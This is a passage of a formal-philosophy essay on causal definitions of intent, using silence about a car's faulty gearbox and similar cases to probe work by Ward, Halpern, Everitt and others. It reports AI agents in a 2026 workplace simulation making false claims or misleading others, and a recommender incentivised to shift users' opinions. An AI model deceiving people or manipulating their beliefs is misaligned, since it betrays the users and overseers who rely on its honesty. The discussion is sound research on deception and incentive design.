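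The published result for this example requires a reference set that contains only policies worse for the algorithm than the addictive one. A helpful policy that matches the user's taste also earns the algorithm a payoff of 1, so it ties with the addictive policy. If the reference set includes the helpful policy, condition 2 holds with nothing held fixed, and the algorithm intends nothing.

The new definition also gives the right result for the seller whose buyer has a 5% chance of taking the car for a rare edition, whatever the seller says. The seller earns an average of 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.25 by staying silent and 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 7 = 7.4 by telling. Holding the buyer's belief fixed only in the ordinary settings raises the average for telling to 10.25, the same as for silence. The seller therefore intends the buyer to think that the car is sound, but does not intend the buyer to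 think that it is rare. The modeller no longer needs to put the two beliefs in separate variables.

### When minimality removes too much

The rule for consequences whose payoffs add up has a counterpart for settings. Suppose silence and telling differ in payoff only through the buyer's belief. A setting's contribution is its probability multiplied by the advantage of silence there. A set of settings passes exactly when the contributions of the settings outside it add up to zero or less. A setting where the buyer is unreachable contributes zero, so it never belongs to a minimal set.

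But a buyer whose mistake benefits the seller can also drop out. Suppose that three kinds of buyer are equally likely and that the seller cannot tell them apart:

- A hard bargainer's mistake is worth 6 to the seller.
- A gentle bargainer's mistake is worth 2.
- A litigious buyer's mistake costs the seller 2, because this buyer will later demand a refund.

Silence is better by (6 + 2 − 2) / 3 = 2 on average. If the hard bargainer is sure to stay mistaken, the other two contributions cancel out and telling becomes as good as silence, so the hard bargainer's mistake is enough on its own. Every set that leaves it out fails, so no minimal set includes the gentle bargainer's mistake.

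Under the definition, the seller does not intentionally cause the gentle bargainer's mistake, even though the seller's silence produces it and the seller profits from it. If the seller knew that the buyer was a gentle bargainer, the same mistake would be intended. This difference is hard to accept as a description of the seller's aims. It arises because the seller makes one choice for all three buyers, and the definition treats as intended only the mistakes needed to explain that choice.

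### What the graph alone can show

Calculations like these require numbers that an outside observer may not have, so Ward and colleagues also give a test that uses only the causal graph. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph contains a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the outcome variable, to the agent's utility.

Soundness, one of the theorem's two halves, means that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the graph must contain such a path. Without a path from the decision to the outcome, the agent cannot affect the outcome, so holding it fixed changes nothing. Without a path from the outcome to the utility, holding the outcome fixed does not change the payoff. In both cases, removing the variable from *Y* would still satisfy condition 2, so *Y* was not minimal. The proof assumes that each variable has its own background factor and that these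 factors are independent.

*Completeness* means that for any graph with such a path, there are equations and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes the outcome. The proof constructs them by giving each variable on the path a highest and a lowest value, and making each variable match the level of the one before it. The agent's policy selects the highest value, and every alternative policy selects the lowest. Holding the outcome at its highest value then gives every alternative the best payoff, so the outcome passes the test.

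In the original car sale, the path *D* → *B* → *P* → *U* runs through the buyer's belief, so the graph is consistent with the seller intending the mistake. When the seller has a train to catch, the graph still has an arrow from the decision to the belief, but the only path from the decision to the utility runs through catching the train. Soundness then rules out an intention to keep the buyer mistaken, whatever the payoffs are.

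However, a path does not prove intent. A modeller might draw the second seller's graph with arrows from belief to price and from price to utility, because prices generally depend on what buyers believe. But the signed contract fixes the price, so the seller still does not intend the mistake. Completeness guarantees only that some numbers on this graph would produce the intention, and these may not include the seller's own.

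### An incentive without an intention

Ward and colleagues took their graphical test from earlier work on incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*. Informally, an agent has this incentive over a variable if choosing how its decision affects that variable, independently of how the decision affects everything else, would matter to its utility.

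To answer it, one lets the decision have its normal effects everywhere except on the chosen variable *X*, which takes the value it would have had under some decision *d*. EU(π, *X* as under *d*) is the resulting expected utility, given what the agent has observed. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π, some decision *d* makes EU(π, *X* as under *d*) different from EU(π). The difference can be a gain or a loss for the agent.

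Suppose the seller gains 5 from disclosing the fault, perhaps because a dealers' association pays a bonus for it. Disclosure is now worth 7 + 5 = 12 and silence is still worth 10, so the seller discloses the fault.

| | Buyer mistaken | Buyer corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays silent | 10 | 7 |
| Seller tells | 15 | 12 |

The seller can reach only two of these four results: silence with a mistaken buyer, and telling with a corrected one. The other two require an intervention. The optimal policy is to tell, which yields 12. If the seller could tell and collect the bonus while the buyer's belief stayed as it would have been under silence, the payoff would be 15. Because 15 differs from 12, the seller has an instrumental control incentive on the buyer's belief.

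Yet this seller corrects the mistake, and so cannot intend to leave the buyer mistaken. The seller doesn't intend the correction either. To show this, we give the bonus its own variable and treat telling as the chosen policy. If the belief is held at *corrected*, silence is worth only 7, less than the 12 from telling. If the bonus is held in place instead, silence is worth 15, so the bonus alone passes the test. The seller intends to collect the bonus, and the buyer's better knowledge is a costly side effect.

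The incentive is just as large when the seller has no bonus and keeps quiet. The seller then gets 10 from silence, but would get 7 if the buyer believed what they would have believed after a disclosure. This difference of 3 is the same whatever candour is worth. The seller intends the mistake only when candour is worth less than 3, because silence is strictly better only in that case. We therefore cannot tell from the incentive whether the seller will deceive or inform the buyer.

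An agent can also have the intention without the incentive. Suppose telling the truth earns the seller nothing, but the seller could instead trade the car in to a dealer for 10. Silence and the trade-in are both optimal. Changing the buyer's belief would make no difference to a seller who trades the car in, so the incentive does not exist under *every* optimal policy. But a sewho chooses silence may still intend the buyer's mistake if the reference set contains only telling the truth.

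Everitt and colleagues recognized this kind of gap. They call the 2015 account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues more refined than their own concept, because it picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does, but they note that it lacks a proper formal definition. Ward and colleagues supply one, prove that intent and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, and conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. The shared criterion supports this conclusion only weakly. It shows that the same graphs allow both, but an agent can still have the incentive without the intention, as the seller with the bonus does.

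The graphical criterion is still useful for designing incentives, because removing the path removes both. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by changing the user's opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions gains it nothing. They add that the model must predict how the original user would respond, without including the effect of earlier posts.

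An employer could pay a car salesperson in the same way, by basing the commission on an independent valuation of the car instead of the sale price. No path would then lead from the buyer's belief to the salesperson's income. The salesperson might still say nothing about the gearbox, perhaps out of laziness, but by soundness they could not intend the buyer's mistake for the sake of the commission. The valuation would have to reflect the car's actual condition, because relying on what this buyer was willing to pay would restore the path.

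### When the buyer also makes a decision

The formal results on intent and incentives cover one agent that makes one decision. Ward and colleagues note that this can model the choice of a whole policy for a long task, and leave models with several decision variables to future work. A seller who could speak up at the viewing, on the test drive and at the signing can be treated as choosing one policy. The definition covers what the seller intends by that policy, but does not identify what the seller intends by keeping quiet on the test drive in particular.

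The restriction to one agent matters more for silence. So far, the buyer has been represented by an equation, under which the buyer believes the car is sound unless the seller says otherwise. A real buyer may draw conclusions from silence itself. The buyer has reason to take silence as a sign that the car is sound if sellers usually disclose faults, but can learn nothing from it if they never do.

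A *causal game* can represent such a buyer. In *Reasoning about causality in games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) give each agent its own decision and utility variables, and add variables for the agents' policies, with arrows that show which policies depend on which. An intervention can then come either after the agents have chosen their policies, as in the tests of intent above, or before, so that they can adapt to it.

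The difference can be large. Hammond and colleagues model a British proposal to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Renewing customers pay £244 before the ban and either £250 or £288 after it, because the insurers know about the ban when they set their prices. Similarly, if buyers in the car sale know about a new duty to disclose faults, they may trust silence more, which would make silence more profitable for a seller who ignores the duty.

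*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a military example with the same structure as silence about a fault. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The army knows which it is, but its opponent does not. The army gains 2 if the opponent does not attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army. In one stable outcome, the army always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army thus hides its weakness by doing what a strong one would do, just as the seller of a faulty car can hide the fault by keeping quiet, as the seller of a sound car would.

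The army does this because, under the paper's payoffs, always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. An honest policy of retreating when weak is worth only 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the opponent attacks the retreating army. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3, so the army intends to influence the opponent's decision. In this model the outcome held fixed is that decision, because Ward, Toni and Belardinelli infer beliefs from behaviour instead of giving them a separate variable. They then define deception using this account of belief and intent.

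In causal games, it is hard to decide whose model to use. Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the structure of the game, which suits a judge or system designer outside the game. But intent usually depends on what the agent itself believes, and the seller may be wrong about how the buyer will interpret silence.

Hammond and colleagues, and Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, both adapt the 2018 definition of intent, including its condition that an intended outcome be the best one possible. Neither adaptation separates settings as the 2024 definition does, so when some buyers would listen and others would not, a silent seller again counts as intending the mistakes of both groups.

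## Whether silence causes the false belief it leaves in place

The calculations so far assume that the seller's choice affects what the buyer believes. One might object that the buyer was mistaken before the seller had a chance to speak, and that nobody can intend to cause something that has already happened. On this view, the seller at most takes advantage of the mistake.

The objection treats the buyer's belief as a single variable. A model can instead use separate variables for the belief when the buyer arrives (*B₀*) and when the buyer pays (*B₁*). Background factors determine *B₀*. The buyer is mistaken when paying only if the buyer was mistaken on arrival and the seller stayed silent, and the price depends only on *B₁*.

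If we hold *B₀* at *mistaken* and the seller tells, the buyer still learns about the gearbox and the seller gets 7 instead of the 10 from silence. If we hold *B₁* at *mistaken*, the seller gets 10 whether they tell or stay silent. The seller therefore intends the mistake at *B₁* but not the one at *B₀*, which no arrow connects to the seller's decision. The objection is right about the original error, but the seller can still intend that the error continue until the buyer has paid.

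### What makes silence a cause

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally *causing* a false belief, so we also need to know whether silence causes the mistake to continue. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use Halpern's definition of an *actual cause*. One or more events are an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. the events and the outcome all happened;
2. there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if those variables had kept their actual values and the events had gone differently, the outcome would not have happened;
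3. no smaller selection of the events meets the first two conditions.

When the set in condition 2 is empty, the condition requires only that the outcome would not have happened without the events. Larger sets handle cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy would have thrown his rock and broken it. Billy did not actually throw, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

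The car sale has no backup cause. If the seller had spoken, the buyer would have known about the gearbox, so the silence is an actual cause of the mistake at *B₁*. The buyer's original error is also an actual cause, since a buyer who arrived well informed would have stayed well informed.

Ward and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that an agent's decision is an actual cause of any outcome the agent intentionally causes. Their proof uses a minimal set of settings, which excludes any setting where speaking would not change the belief, such as those with a buyer who ignores warnings. Speaking must therefore change the belief in every setting that remains, as condition 2 requires. From the theorem they derive Corollary 8, that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where every policy leads to it.

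The theorem concerns the agent's own model. A seller may think that speaking up would have corrected a buyer's mistake, when the buyer was wearing earphones and might not have heard. The silence then causes the mistake in the seller's model, but may not have caused it in reality.

### Producing a mistake and prolonging one

Suppose another buyer arrives with no view about the gearbox, and the seller says it is new. The lie earns the seller 10, and the truth would have earned 7. Each step of the test for intent gives the same result as it did for the silent seller. The formalism compares the values of the decision variable without distinguishing actions from omissions, and *silent* is only a label for one of those values.

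This equal treatment omits a distinction that many people care about. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, notes that by common-sense morality it is far worse to pinch your little brother than to allow someone else to pinch him. McGrath argues that the categories of making something happen and allowing it to happen overlap, so one act can be both. Even so, a judge may want to know whether the seller caused the buyer's mistake or the buyer was already mistaken. The model includes this information in *B₀*, the buyer's belief on arrival, but the definitions of intent do not use it.

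A mistake that continues also tends to have more causes. The liar's buyer is mistaken because of what one person said, whereas the silent seller's buyer stays mistaken because nobody who could have corrected the mistake did. McGrath illustrates the problem with a plant. Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. If he had, it would have lived, so by a simple counterfactual test he caused its death too. It seems that either omissions never cause anything or they cause far more than common sense allows.

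McGrath's solution is that causation by omission depends partly on norms, such as the one Barry broke. The philosophers David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett offer a rival explanation without norms, in which Carlos's omission is also a cause but is usually too irrelevant to mention. McGrath replies that people don't just fail to mention Carlos; they deny that he caused the plant's death, and they believe the denial even after someone points out that the plant would have lived if he had watered it.

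Halpern's definition gives the same result as Lewis's account here. If a neighbour had also heard the gearbox grinding and could have warned the buyer, the neighbour's silence is an actual cause of the buyer's continuing mistake. Counting so many silences as causes is only a small problem for an account of deception that also requires intent, because the neighbour gains nothing from the mistake and so does not intend it.

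A more radical objection is that silence causes nothing. Clarke, in *Reply to Sartorio*, doubts that an absence can have causal powers. Clarke later became noncommittal, according to *Omissions*, a review of Clarke's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The definitions of intent can apply either way, because they require only that the buyer would have believed something else if the seller had spoken. If absences cannot be causes, the seller still intends the mistake to continue, but has not deceived the buyer under a definition of deception that requires causation.

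### Keeping quiet on purpose

Philosophers also disagree about what makes an omission intentional. In the paper that Carolina Sartorio criticised, Clarke proposed that the agent must have an intention not to act, or a similar intention, and that this intention must cause some of what the agent then thinks and does. For example, a seller who has decided not to mention the gearbox might steer the conversation towards the tyres.

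Sartorio's "Omissions and Causalism" (2009) instead traces a typical intentional omission to another omission. On this view, the seller keeps quiet because they did not form an intention to speak. Her argument relies on treating that mental omission and whatever mental act took place instead as rival candidates for the cause of the silence. Bacchini (2018), in "Reconciling omissions and causalism", denies that they are rivals. Clarke objects that on Sartorio's view the failure to form an intention must itself be intentional, and that she does not explain what makes it so.

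Clarke's own proposal has problems too. In his example, Ann decides not to pick Bob up from the airport and plays the piano instead. Sartorio points out that Ann's playing seems to come from her intention to play, not from her intention to leave Bob there. Clarke answers that the intention to leave Bob led to the intention to play, because it made Ann consider what else to do. But his later book drops the requirement of an intention not to act, conceding more than he did in his reply to Sartorio.

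The formal definitions avoid this dispute by requiring no particular mental event. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action if the agent had an alternative and did not expect a higher payoff from it. This test is easy to apply, but it attributes intent too readily when the agent never considers the alternative. Suppose a seller knows that the gearbox is failing but never thinks to mention it. The payoffs are still 10 and 7, so under the definition the seller intends both the silence and the buyer's mistake. Sartorio and Clarke agree that someone who never thinks of an act does not intentionally omit to intend it.

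A modeller can get the right result by removing *tell* from the seller's options, since an agent with only one option intends nothing by taking it. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber could save himself by dropping a companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he accidentally lets go of the rope. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the same approach to this case and argue that the climber had no alternative at that point. To treat the absent-minded seller similarly, a modeller would have to know which options the seller considered, and the payoffs do not contain that information.

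### Two owners who both stay silent

Now suppose the car has two owners and the buyer will believe in the fault only if both mention it. Each owner gets 10 if the buyer stays mistaken and 7 otherwise. Each is certain that the other will say nothing, so each expects 10 whether they tell the buyer or stay silent. Telling is already as good as silence with nothing held fixed, so neither owner intends the mistake, even though both profit from it and together they could have corrected it.

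The two silences are an actual cause only together, because changing just one of them leaves the buyer mistaken. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call each silence *part of a cause*.

Sartorio (2004) discusses a case with this structure in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*. Two workers in separate rooms must each press a button to prevent an explosion. Both keep reading their magazines, and the plant explodes. Sartorio argues that each worker is responsible for the explosion although neither worker's failure caused it. To show this, she imagines that the second button is jammed and nobody is in charge of it. The first worker's failure then makes no difference. If it still counted as a cause, so would almost any omission that an obstacle made irrelevant. The first worker's failure has the same effects whether a person or a jam keeps the second button from being pressed, so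 it did not cause the explosion in the original case either.

On her account, the failure to press the two buttons together caused the explosion. Each worker is responsible for that joint failure, and through it for the explosion. Otherwise two people could escape responsibility for a disaster because both behaved badly.

Each failure was part of a cause in Halpern's sense, but this does not explain the difference between Sartorio's two cases, so it does not support the claim that responsibility follows causation. When the other button is jammed, the worker's failure is also part of a cause, yet Sartorio thinks that this worker is responsible only for not trying.

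Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar difficulty with fishermen who jointly exhaust a fish stock, each expecting the others to overfish. Their measure assigns each fisherman little blame, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also assessing the group as a single agent. If the two owners are assessed this way, the pair gets 20 if both stay silent and 14 if both speak. When the buyer's belief is held fixed at *mistaken*, speaking is also worth 20, so the pair intends the mistake. This result holds only if the reference set contains just the option in which both speak. If the set also contains the option in which one owner speaks, that option ties with silence even when the belief is not held fixed, and the pair intends nothing.

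The verdict on each owner also depends on that owner being certain that the other will stay silent. If an owner sees a 1% chance that the other will speak, telling is worth 9.97 and silence is strictly better. By the 2018 definition, that owner now intends the buyer's mistake, but by the 2024 definition the owner intentionally causes it only in the settings where the other speaks. Since both in fact stayed silent, neither intentionally caused the actual mistake. Two owners could therefore each plan to keep the buyer mistaken, and get that result, without either intentionally causing it, even if each was 99% sure that the other would speak.

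### A friend who would undo the warning

Suppose instead that there is one seller and the buyer has brought a friend who loves the car. If the seller mentions the gearbox, the friend will persuade the buyer that it is fine, so the buyer will stay mistaken whatever the seller does.

A seller who knows that the buyer would ignore a warning intends nothing by staying silent. A seller who doesn't know this expects a payoff of 7 from telling the buyer, and so intends the mistake, even though both sellers stay silent.

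If the model has a variable for whether the friend steps in, the silence is an actual cause of the buyer's mistake in both cases. The friend is a backup cause, like Billy with his rock. The friend did not step in because the seller said nothing, and if the seller had spoken and the friend had still not stepped in, the buyer would have learned the truth. The seller who knows about the friend therefore causes the mistake and profits from it without intending it.

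This result depends on the choice of variable. If the model records only that a persuasive friend is *present*, then with the friend's presence held fixed, the buyer stays mistaken even if warned, and the silence is not a cause by itself. Sartorio describes a bystander who lets a child drown, unaware that sharks would have prevented a rescue, and holds that the bystander did not cause the death. Halpern's definition gives the same result if the model has a variable for the sharks' presence, but not if it has one for their attack.

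The friend example also shows a gap in the proof of Corollary 8. Ward and colleagues reason that if no policy changes an outcome, the decision is not an actual cause of it, and so by Theorem 7 the agent does not intend it. The first step treats causation as plain dependence, with no other variable held fixed. But their own definition of actual cause, like Halpern's, allows other variables to be held at their actual values, and under that definition the silence can cause a mistake that no policy would have changed.

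The corollary follows directly from the definition of intent when the belief is the only variable held fixed. If the buyer will be mistaken anyway, fixing the belief at *mistaken* changes nothing, so minimality removes the belief. But the corollary can fail when the test also holds a second variable fixed. Suppose the seller knows about the friend, and that the friend's stepping in would start an argument that leaves the seller worse off by 1. Silence is worth 10 and telling is worth 9.

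| Held fixed while the seller tells | Payoff | Result against 10 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | Fails |
| The buyer stays mistaken | 9 | Fails |
| The friend does not step in | 7 | Fails |
| Both | 10 | Passes |

The two variables form a minimal set, so by the definition the seller intentionally causes the mistake, although the buyer would have been mistaken under either policy. Corollary 8 is therefore false as stated. Theorem 7 still holds with a small change to its proof, which must also keep the other variables in the minimal set at their actual values. If the friend does not intervene and the seller speaks, the buyer learns the truth, so the silence is an actual cause.

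The verdict is hard to believe, since this seller seems to want only to avoid an argument. Adding a separate variable worked for the lost afternoon and the inspection, but adding one for the argument does not help here. The argument then passes the test alone, but the friend's stepping in and the buyer's belief still form a second minimal set. The modeller has to remove the variable for the friend's stepping in and keep only the one for the argument it leads to. The seller then intends to affect only the argument, not the buyer's false belief.

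## Silence with more than one reason

An agent who profits from someone's mistake often has a second reason to keep quiet, because telling the person takes time, can be embarrassing and may break a promise. The *cost of speaking* is whatever the agent loses by disclosing the mistake, apart from losses caused by the change in the listener's belief.

The car seller again dislikes admitting faults, so mentioning the gearbox reduces the payoff by 1, but this time that effort has its own variable. Silence is still worth 10, but telling is now worth 7 − 1 = 6.

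| Held fixed while the seller tells | Payoff | Result against 10 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | Fails |
| The buyer stays mistaken | 9 | Fails |
| The seller is spared the effort | 7 | Fails |
| Both | 10 | Passes |

When speaking took no effort, the buyer's false belief passed the test for intent by itself, but now it passes only together with avoiding the effort. The two form a minimal set, so the seller intends both to keep the buyer mistaken and to avoid the effort. With only one setting, the 2018 and 2024 definitions agree on this.

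The result seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow that people can intend to avoid a loss. In one of their examples, an agent saves George instead of both Tom and Jim, because rescuing those two would ruin a new pair of shoes. Compared with someone who rescues Tom and Jim, this agent intends both to save George and to protect the shoes.

### A gain too small to matter

Suppose the seller is painfully shy. Avoiding the effort of mentioning the gearbox is worth 5 to the seller, while the buyer's mistake is worth only 0.01. Silence is worth 10 and telling is worth 4.99. Telling would be worth 5 if the buyer's belief were held at *mistaken*, and 9.99 if the seller were spared the effort. Telling is worth as much as silence only if both are held fixed, so under the definition this seller intends the buyer's mistake too.

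That is hard to accept, because the shy seller would have stayed silent even if the mistake had been worth nothing. The simple counterfactual test gives the opposite answer. If the buyer were certain to stay mistaken, silence would still beat telling by 10 to 5, so by this test the seller does not intend the mistake.

But the simple test also clears the first seller, who gains 3 from the mistake and saves only 1 in effort, just as it cleared Louis when he wanted both victims dead. That seller would keep quiet if the buyer were sure to stay mistaken (10 against 9), and would also keep quiet if speaking took no effort (10 against 7). Saving even 0.01 in effort would be enough to clear a seller who gained thousands from the buyer's mistake.

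The longer definition gives the wrong result for the shy seller because it depends on what must be held fixed before telling is *at least as good* as silence. When the seller has no reason to speak, telling matches silence only once every advantage of silence is removed, including the last 0.01.

### When the agent has a reason to speak

The *pull towards candour* is whatever the agent gains by disclosing, apart from the effect on the listener's belief. It might be a bonus for honesty or the relief of a clear conscience. Suppose the listener's false belief is worth 0.5 to the seller, the effort of speaking lowers the payoff by 5, and the pull towards candour is worth 1. Disclosing is then worth 10 − 0.5 − 5 + 1 = 5.5. It is worth 6 with the belief held fixed, which fails the test, and 10.5 with the effort spared, which passes. The seller now intends only to avoid the effort, and the false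 belief is a side effect.

By the earlier rule for payoffs that add up, a seller with these two reasons for silence intends the mistake in exactly two situations:

- The gain from the mistake is larger than the pull towards candour, so the gain would have kept the seller quiet by itself.
- The cost of speaking is no larger than the pull, so the seller would not have preferred silence without the gain.

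The gain must have been either sufficient or necessary for the silence. Neither paper states this result, which assumes that telling is the only alternative and that the seller strictly prefers silence.

The result has an odd consequence for the seller with a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 5. As the pull grows from zero, the seller intends the mistake while the pull is below 0.5, does not intend it from 0.5 to just under 5, and intends it again from 5 to just under 5.5. The last range makes sense because the extra 0.5 decides the outcome there, but it doesn't in the first range.

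One can defend the result for the first range. If speaking became effortless, a seller with a strong enough pull towards candour would speak, while a seller with none would stay silent for the sake of 0.01. The second seller cares less about the buyer, which may matter when judging character. But this only shows what the sellers would do in another situation. Ward and colleagues set out to define an agent's actual reasons for choosing its policy, and the shy seller chose silence because of shyness.

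### Where the model records the cost

The verdict on the first seller depended on giving the effort its own variable. A modeller could instead draw an arrow directly from the decision to the payoff and subtract 1 whenever the seller speaks. The seller has the same options and payoffs in both models, but the results for intent differ.

The 2018 definition treats utility as a function of the whole outcome, so utility cannot be held fixed as a variable can. Without a variable for the effort, holding both the belief and the purchase fixed raises the utility of telling only to 9. No set of outcomes then meets the definition, so under it the seller does not intend to affect anything, not even the price.

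Ward and colleagues treat utility as a variable, or as several variables whose values add up. If the model has a single utility variable, we can hold it at 10 while the seller tells the buyer. That variable then passes the test for intent by itself. Any set that contains the belief either fails the test or also contains the utility variable, which makes the set larger than necessary. The seller therefore intends the payoff but not the false belief that produces it.

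This happens whenever speaking takes any effort at all. A seller who gains 3 from the buyer's mistake and saves 0.01 in effort by staying silent does not intend the mistake if the model has one utility variable, but does if the model splits the same utility into one variable for the sale and another for the effort.

Merging the seller's cost into the payoff removes an intention, but merging variables can also create one, as in one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's trolley cases. An agent diverts a trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If being hit and dying are separate variables, the agent intends the man to be hit but not to die. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death.

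Giving each valued thing its own variable, as advised earlier, avoids the second problem but not the first. The definition implies that both the first seller and the shy seller intend the mistake if the variables are separate, and that neither does if there is a single utility variable. Neither model distinguishes the seller who is mainly protecting the price from the one who is mainly avoiding an awkward conversation.

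### Why lies are easier to classify

Lying is usually more trouble than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story, remember it and risk exposure. Suppose this trouble lowers the seller's payoff from lying about the gearbox by 1, so that the lie is worth 9 and the truth is worth 7. If the buyer were sure to believe the car is sound anyway, telling the truth would be worth 10, and the seller would do that instead. The belief therefore passes the test for intent by itself, and the liar intends it.

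Here the penalty for lying works like a pull towards candour, because it favours telling the truth. It also prevents the shy seller's problem, because a seller who would gain 0.01 from a lie but lose 5 by telling it doesn't lie. If someone lies despite the penalty and has no other reason to lie, the false belief must have been worth more to them than the penalty. We can't infer this when a shy person says nothing.

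How the model records the cost also matters less for lies. With the belief held fixed, the truth is worth 10 and the lie 9, whether the liar's cost has its own variable or is part of a single utility variable.

This asymmetry comes from which option takes more effort, not from the difference between acting and omitting. If the buyer asks about the gearbox, saying "it's fine" takes a second, while an honest answer may take an awkward half hour. The lie then saves effort, and the calculation is the same as for silence. Conversely, keeping quiet takes effort if the seller has to dodge repeated questions. If it takes more effort than speaking up, the false belief passes the test on its own, as it does for the liar.

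### The lawyer and the doctor

The next two cases and their numbers are invented. In the first, the seller's lawyer learns about the gearbox fault in confidence and attends the signing. The lawyer earns 10 whatever the buyer believes but would lose 50 in penalties for revealing the fault, so silence is worth 10 and telling is worth −40. Without the penalty, telling would also be worth 10, so avoiding the penalty passes the test on its own. The lawyer does not directly intend the buyer's mistake, but obliquely intends it under Ashton's definition because it is a foreseen side effect.

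Now suppose the buyer's mistake is worth 0.01 to the lawyer because a grateful client might send more work. If silence is worth 10, telling without the penalty is worth 9.99. The penalty no longer passes on its own, so the lawyer intends the mistake, even though the penalty is 5,000 times as large as the gain. But if the lawyer also feels sorry for the buyer, and speaking up is worth an extra 0.5 as a result, telling without the penalty is worth 10.49. The lawyer then intends only to avoid the penalty, so the verdict depends on a feeling that made no difference to what the lawyer did.

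One could reply that a lawyer in this position has no real choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a similar reply for someone who acts with a gun to their head. The person does not intend the demanded action if the modeller includes no other option, but does if the modeller also includes refusing and dying. Removing *tell* from the lawyer's options would clear the lawyer who gains 0.01, but it would also clear one who gains 1,000 and would have kept quiet even without a duty of confidentiality.

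*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) placed AI agents in a comparable conflict by simulating a workplace in which they assigned tasks on behalf of employees. Two of the employees wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them, and had told others so in confidence. Their agents had to ask for a different task without revealing the reason, while the agent chairing the discussion kept pressing for one. Of the 135 agents that pursued this preference and were based on openly available models, 41 made false claims and 66 misdirected the other agents with true statements. The remaining 28 showed no deception, and most of them declined to explain.

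Taraz and colleagues class withholding as honest and define deception without reference to intent. Under the formal definitions of intent, withholding could be judged more harshly. Suppose an agent's refusal to explain leaves its colleagues with the false belief that the reason is an ordinary one, and this belief helps the agent get the task. If the agent has no inclination to be candid, it intends the belief under these definitions, even if confidentiality alone would have kept it silent.

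The same experiment varied the instructions about confidentiality, which is similar to giving agents a stronger reason not to speak. The share of agents that disclosed the preference fell from 71% with no confidentiality instructions to 29% with medium ones and 1% with strong ones. The share that did not deceive also fell, from 38% to 20% and 21%. Because the agents were under pressure to give reasons, discouraging disclosure led more of them to mislead, not only to stay silent.

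The doctor's case differs from the lawyer's because the patient's false belief does some good. A seriously ill patient wrongly thinks a treatment is working, and the doctor says nothing because the hope keeps the patient calm. Suppose the calm is worth 4 to the doctor and nothing else matters. If the patient were sure to stay hopeful, and therefore calm, even after hearing the truth, telling the truth would be just as good as silence, so the doctor intends the false hope. A kind motive does not change this, since the hope is the means of keeping the patient calm.

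The result changes if the doctor has mixed reasons. Suppose the doctor also assigns a value of 5 to the patient's chance to put their affairs in order, which requires knowing the truth, and a value of −2 to having the painful conversation. Silence is worth 4 and telling is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the doctor still says nothing.

| Held fixed while the doctor tells | Payoff | Result against 4 for silence |
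|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Fails |
| The patient keeps the false hope | 2 | Fails |
| The patient stays calm | 7 | Passes |
| The doctor is spared the conversation | 5 | Passes |

The doctor intends to keep the patient calm and to avoid the conversation, but does not intend the false hope, even though the hope is the only thing keeping the patient calm. This violates means-end consistency, which held for the coffee robot. Means-end consistency fails for the doctor because holding the hope fixed also keeps the patient from making plans, which cancels out the value of the calm.

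### Possible repairs

Courts face a similar problem when someone acts from both a lawful and an unlawful motive, such as an employer who fires a worker because of both absenteeism and ethnicity. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, finds that nearly all areas of American law use one of four rules. Depending on the rule, the unlawful motive counts if it was the only motive, if it was the main one, if the person would not have acted without it, or if it was present at all. Verstein separates motive (why someone acts) from intent (what they want to do). The formal definitions of intent concern the reasons for an action, so they deal with what Verstein calls motive.

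The table applies three possible tests, along with the 2018 and 2024 definitions, to sellers with different payoffs. "Necessary" means the seller would not have preferred silence if there had been no gain. "Sufficient" means the gain would have kept the seller silent even if speaking had no cost. "Main" means the gain is larger than the cost of speaking.

| Gain from mistake | Cost of speaking | Pull towards candour | Intended by the definitions? | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Main? |
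|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Asking whether the gain was necessary amounts to the simple counterfactual test again, so it has the same problem with the first seller. The test is nevertheless a popular legal rule, and Verstein reports in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018) that courts increasingly use it.

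Asking whether the gain was sufficient by itself does not help the shy seller in the second row, because even a gain of 0.01 is enough to keep someone quiet who has no reason to speak. A version of this test appears in debates about Kant, who held that an action has moral worth when it comes from duty. According to Ferguson's *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Richard Henson reads Kant as requiring that the motive of duty be sufficient by itself, while Barbara Herman requires that it be the primary motive.

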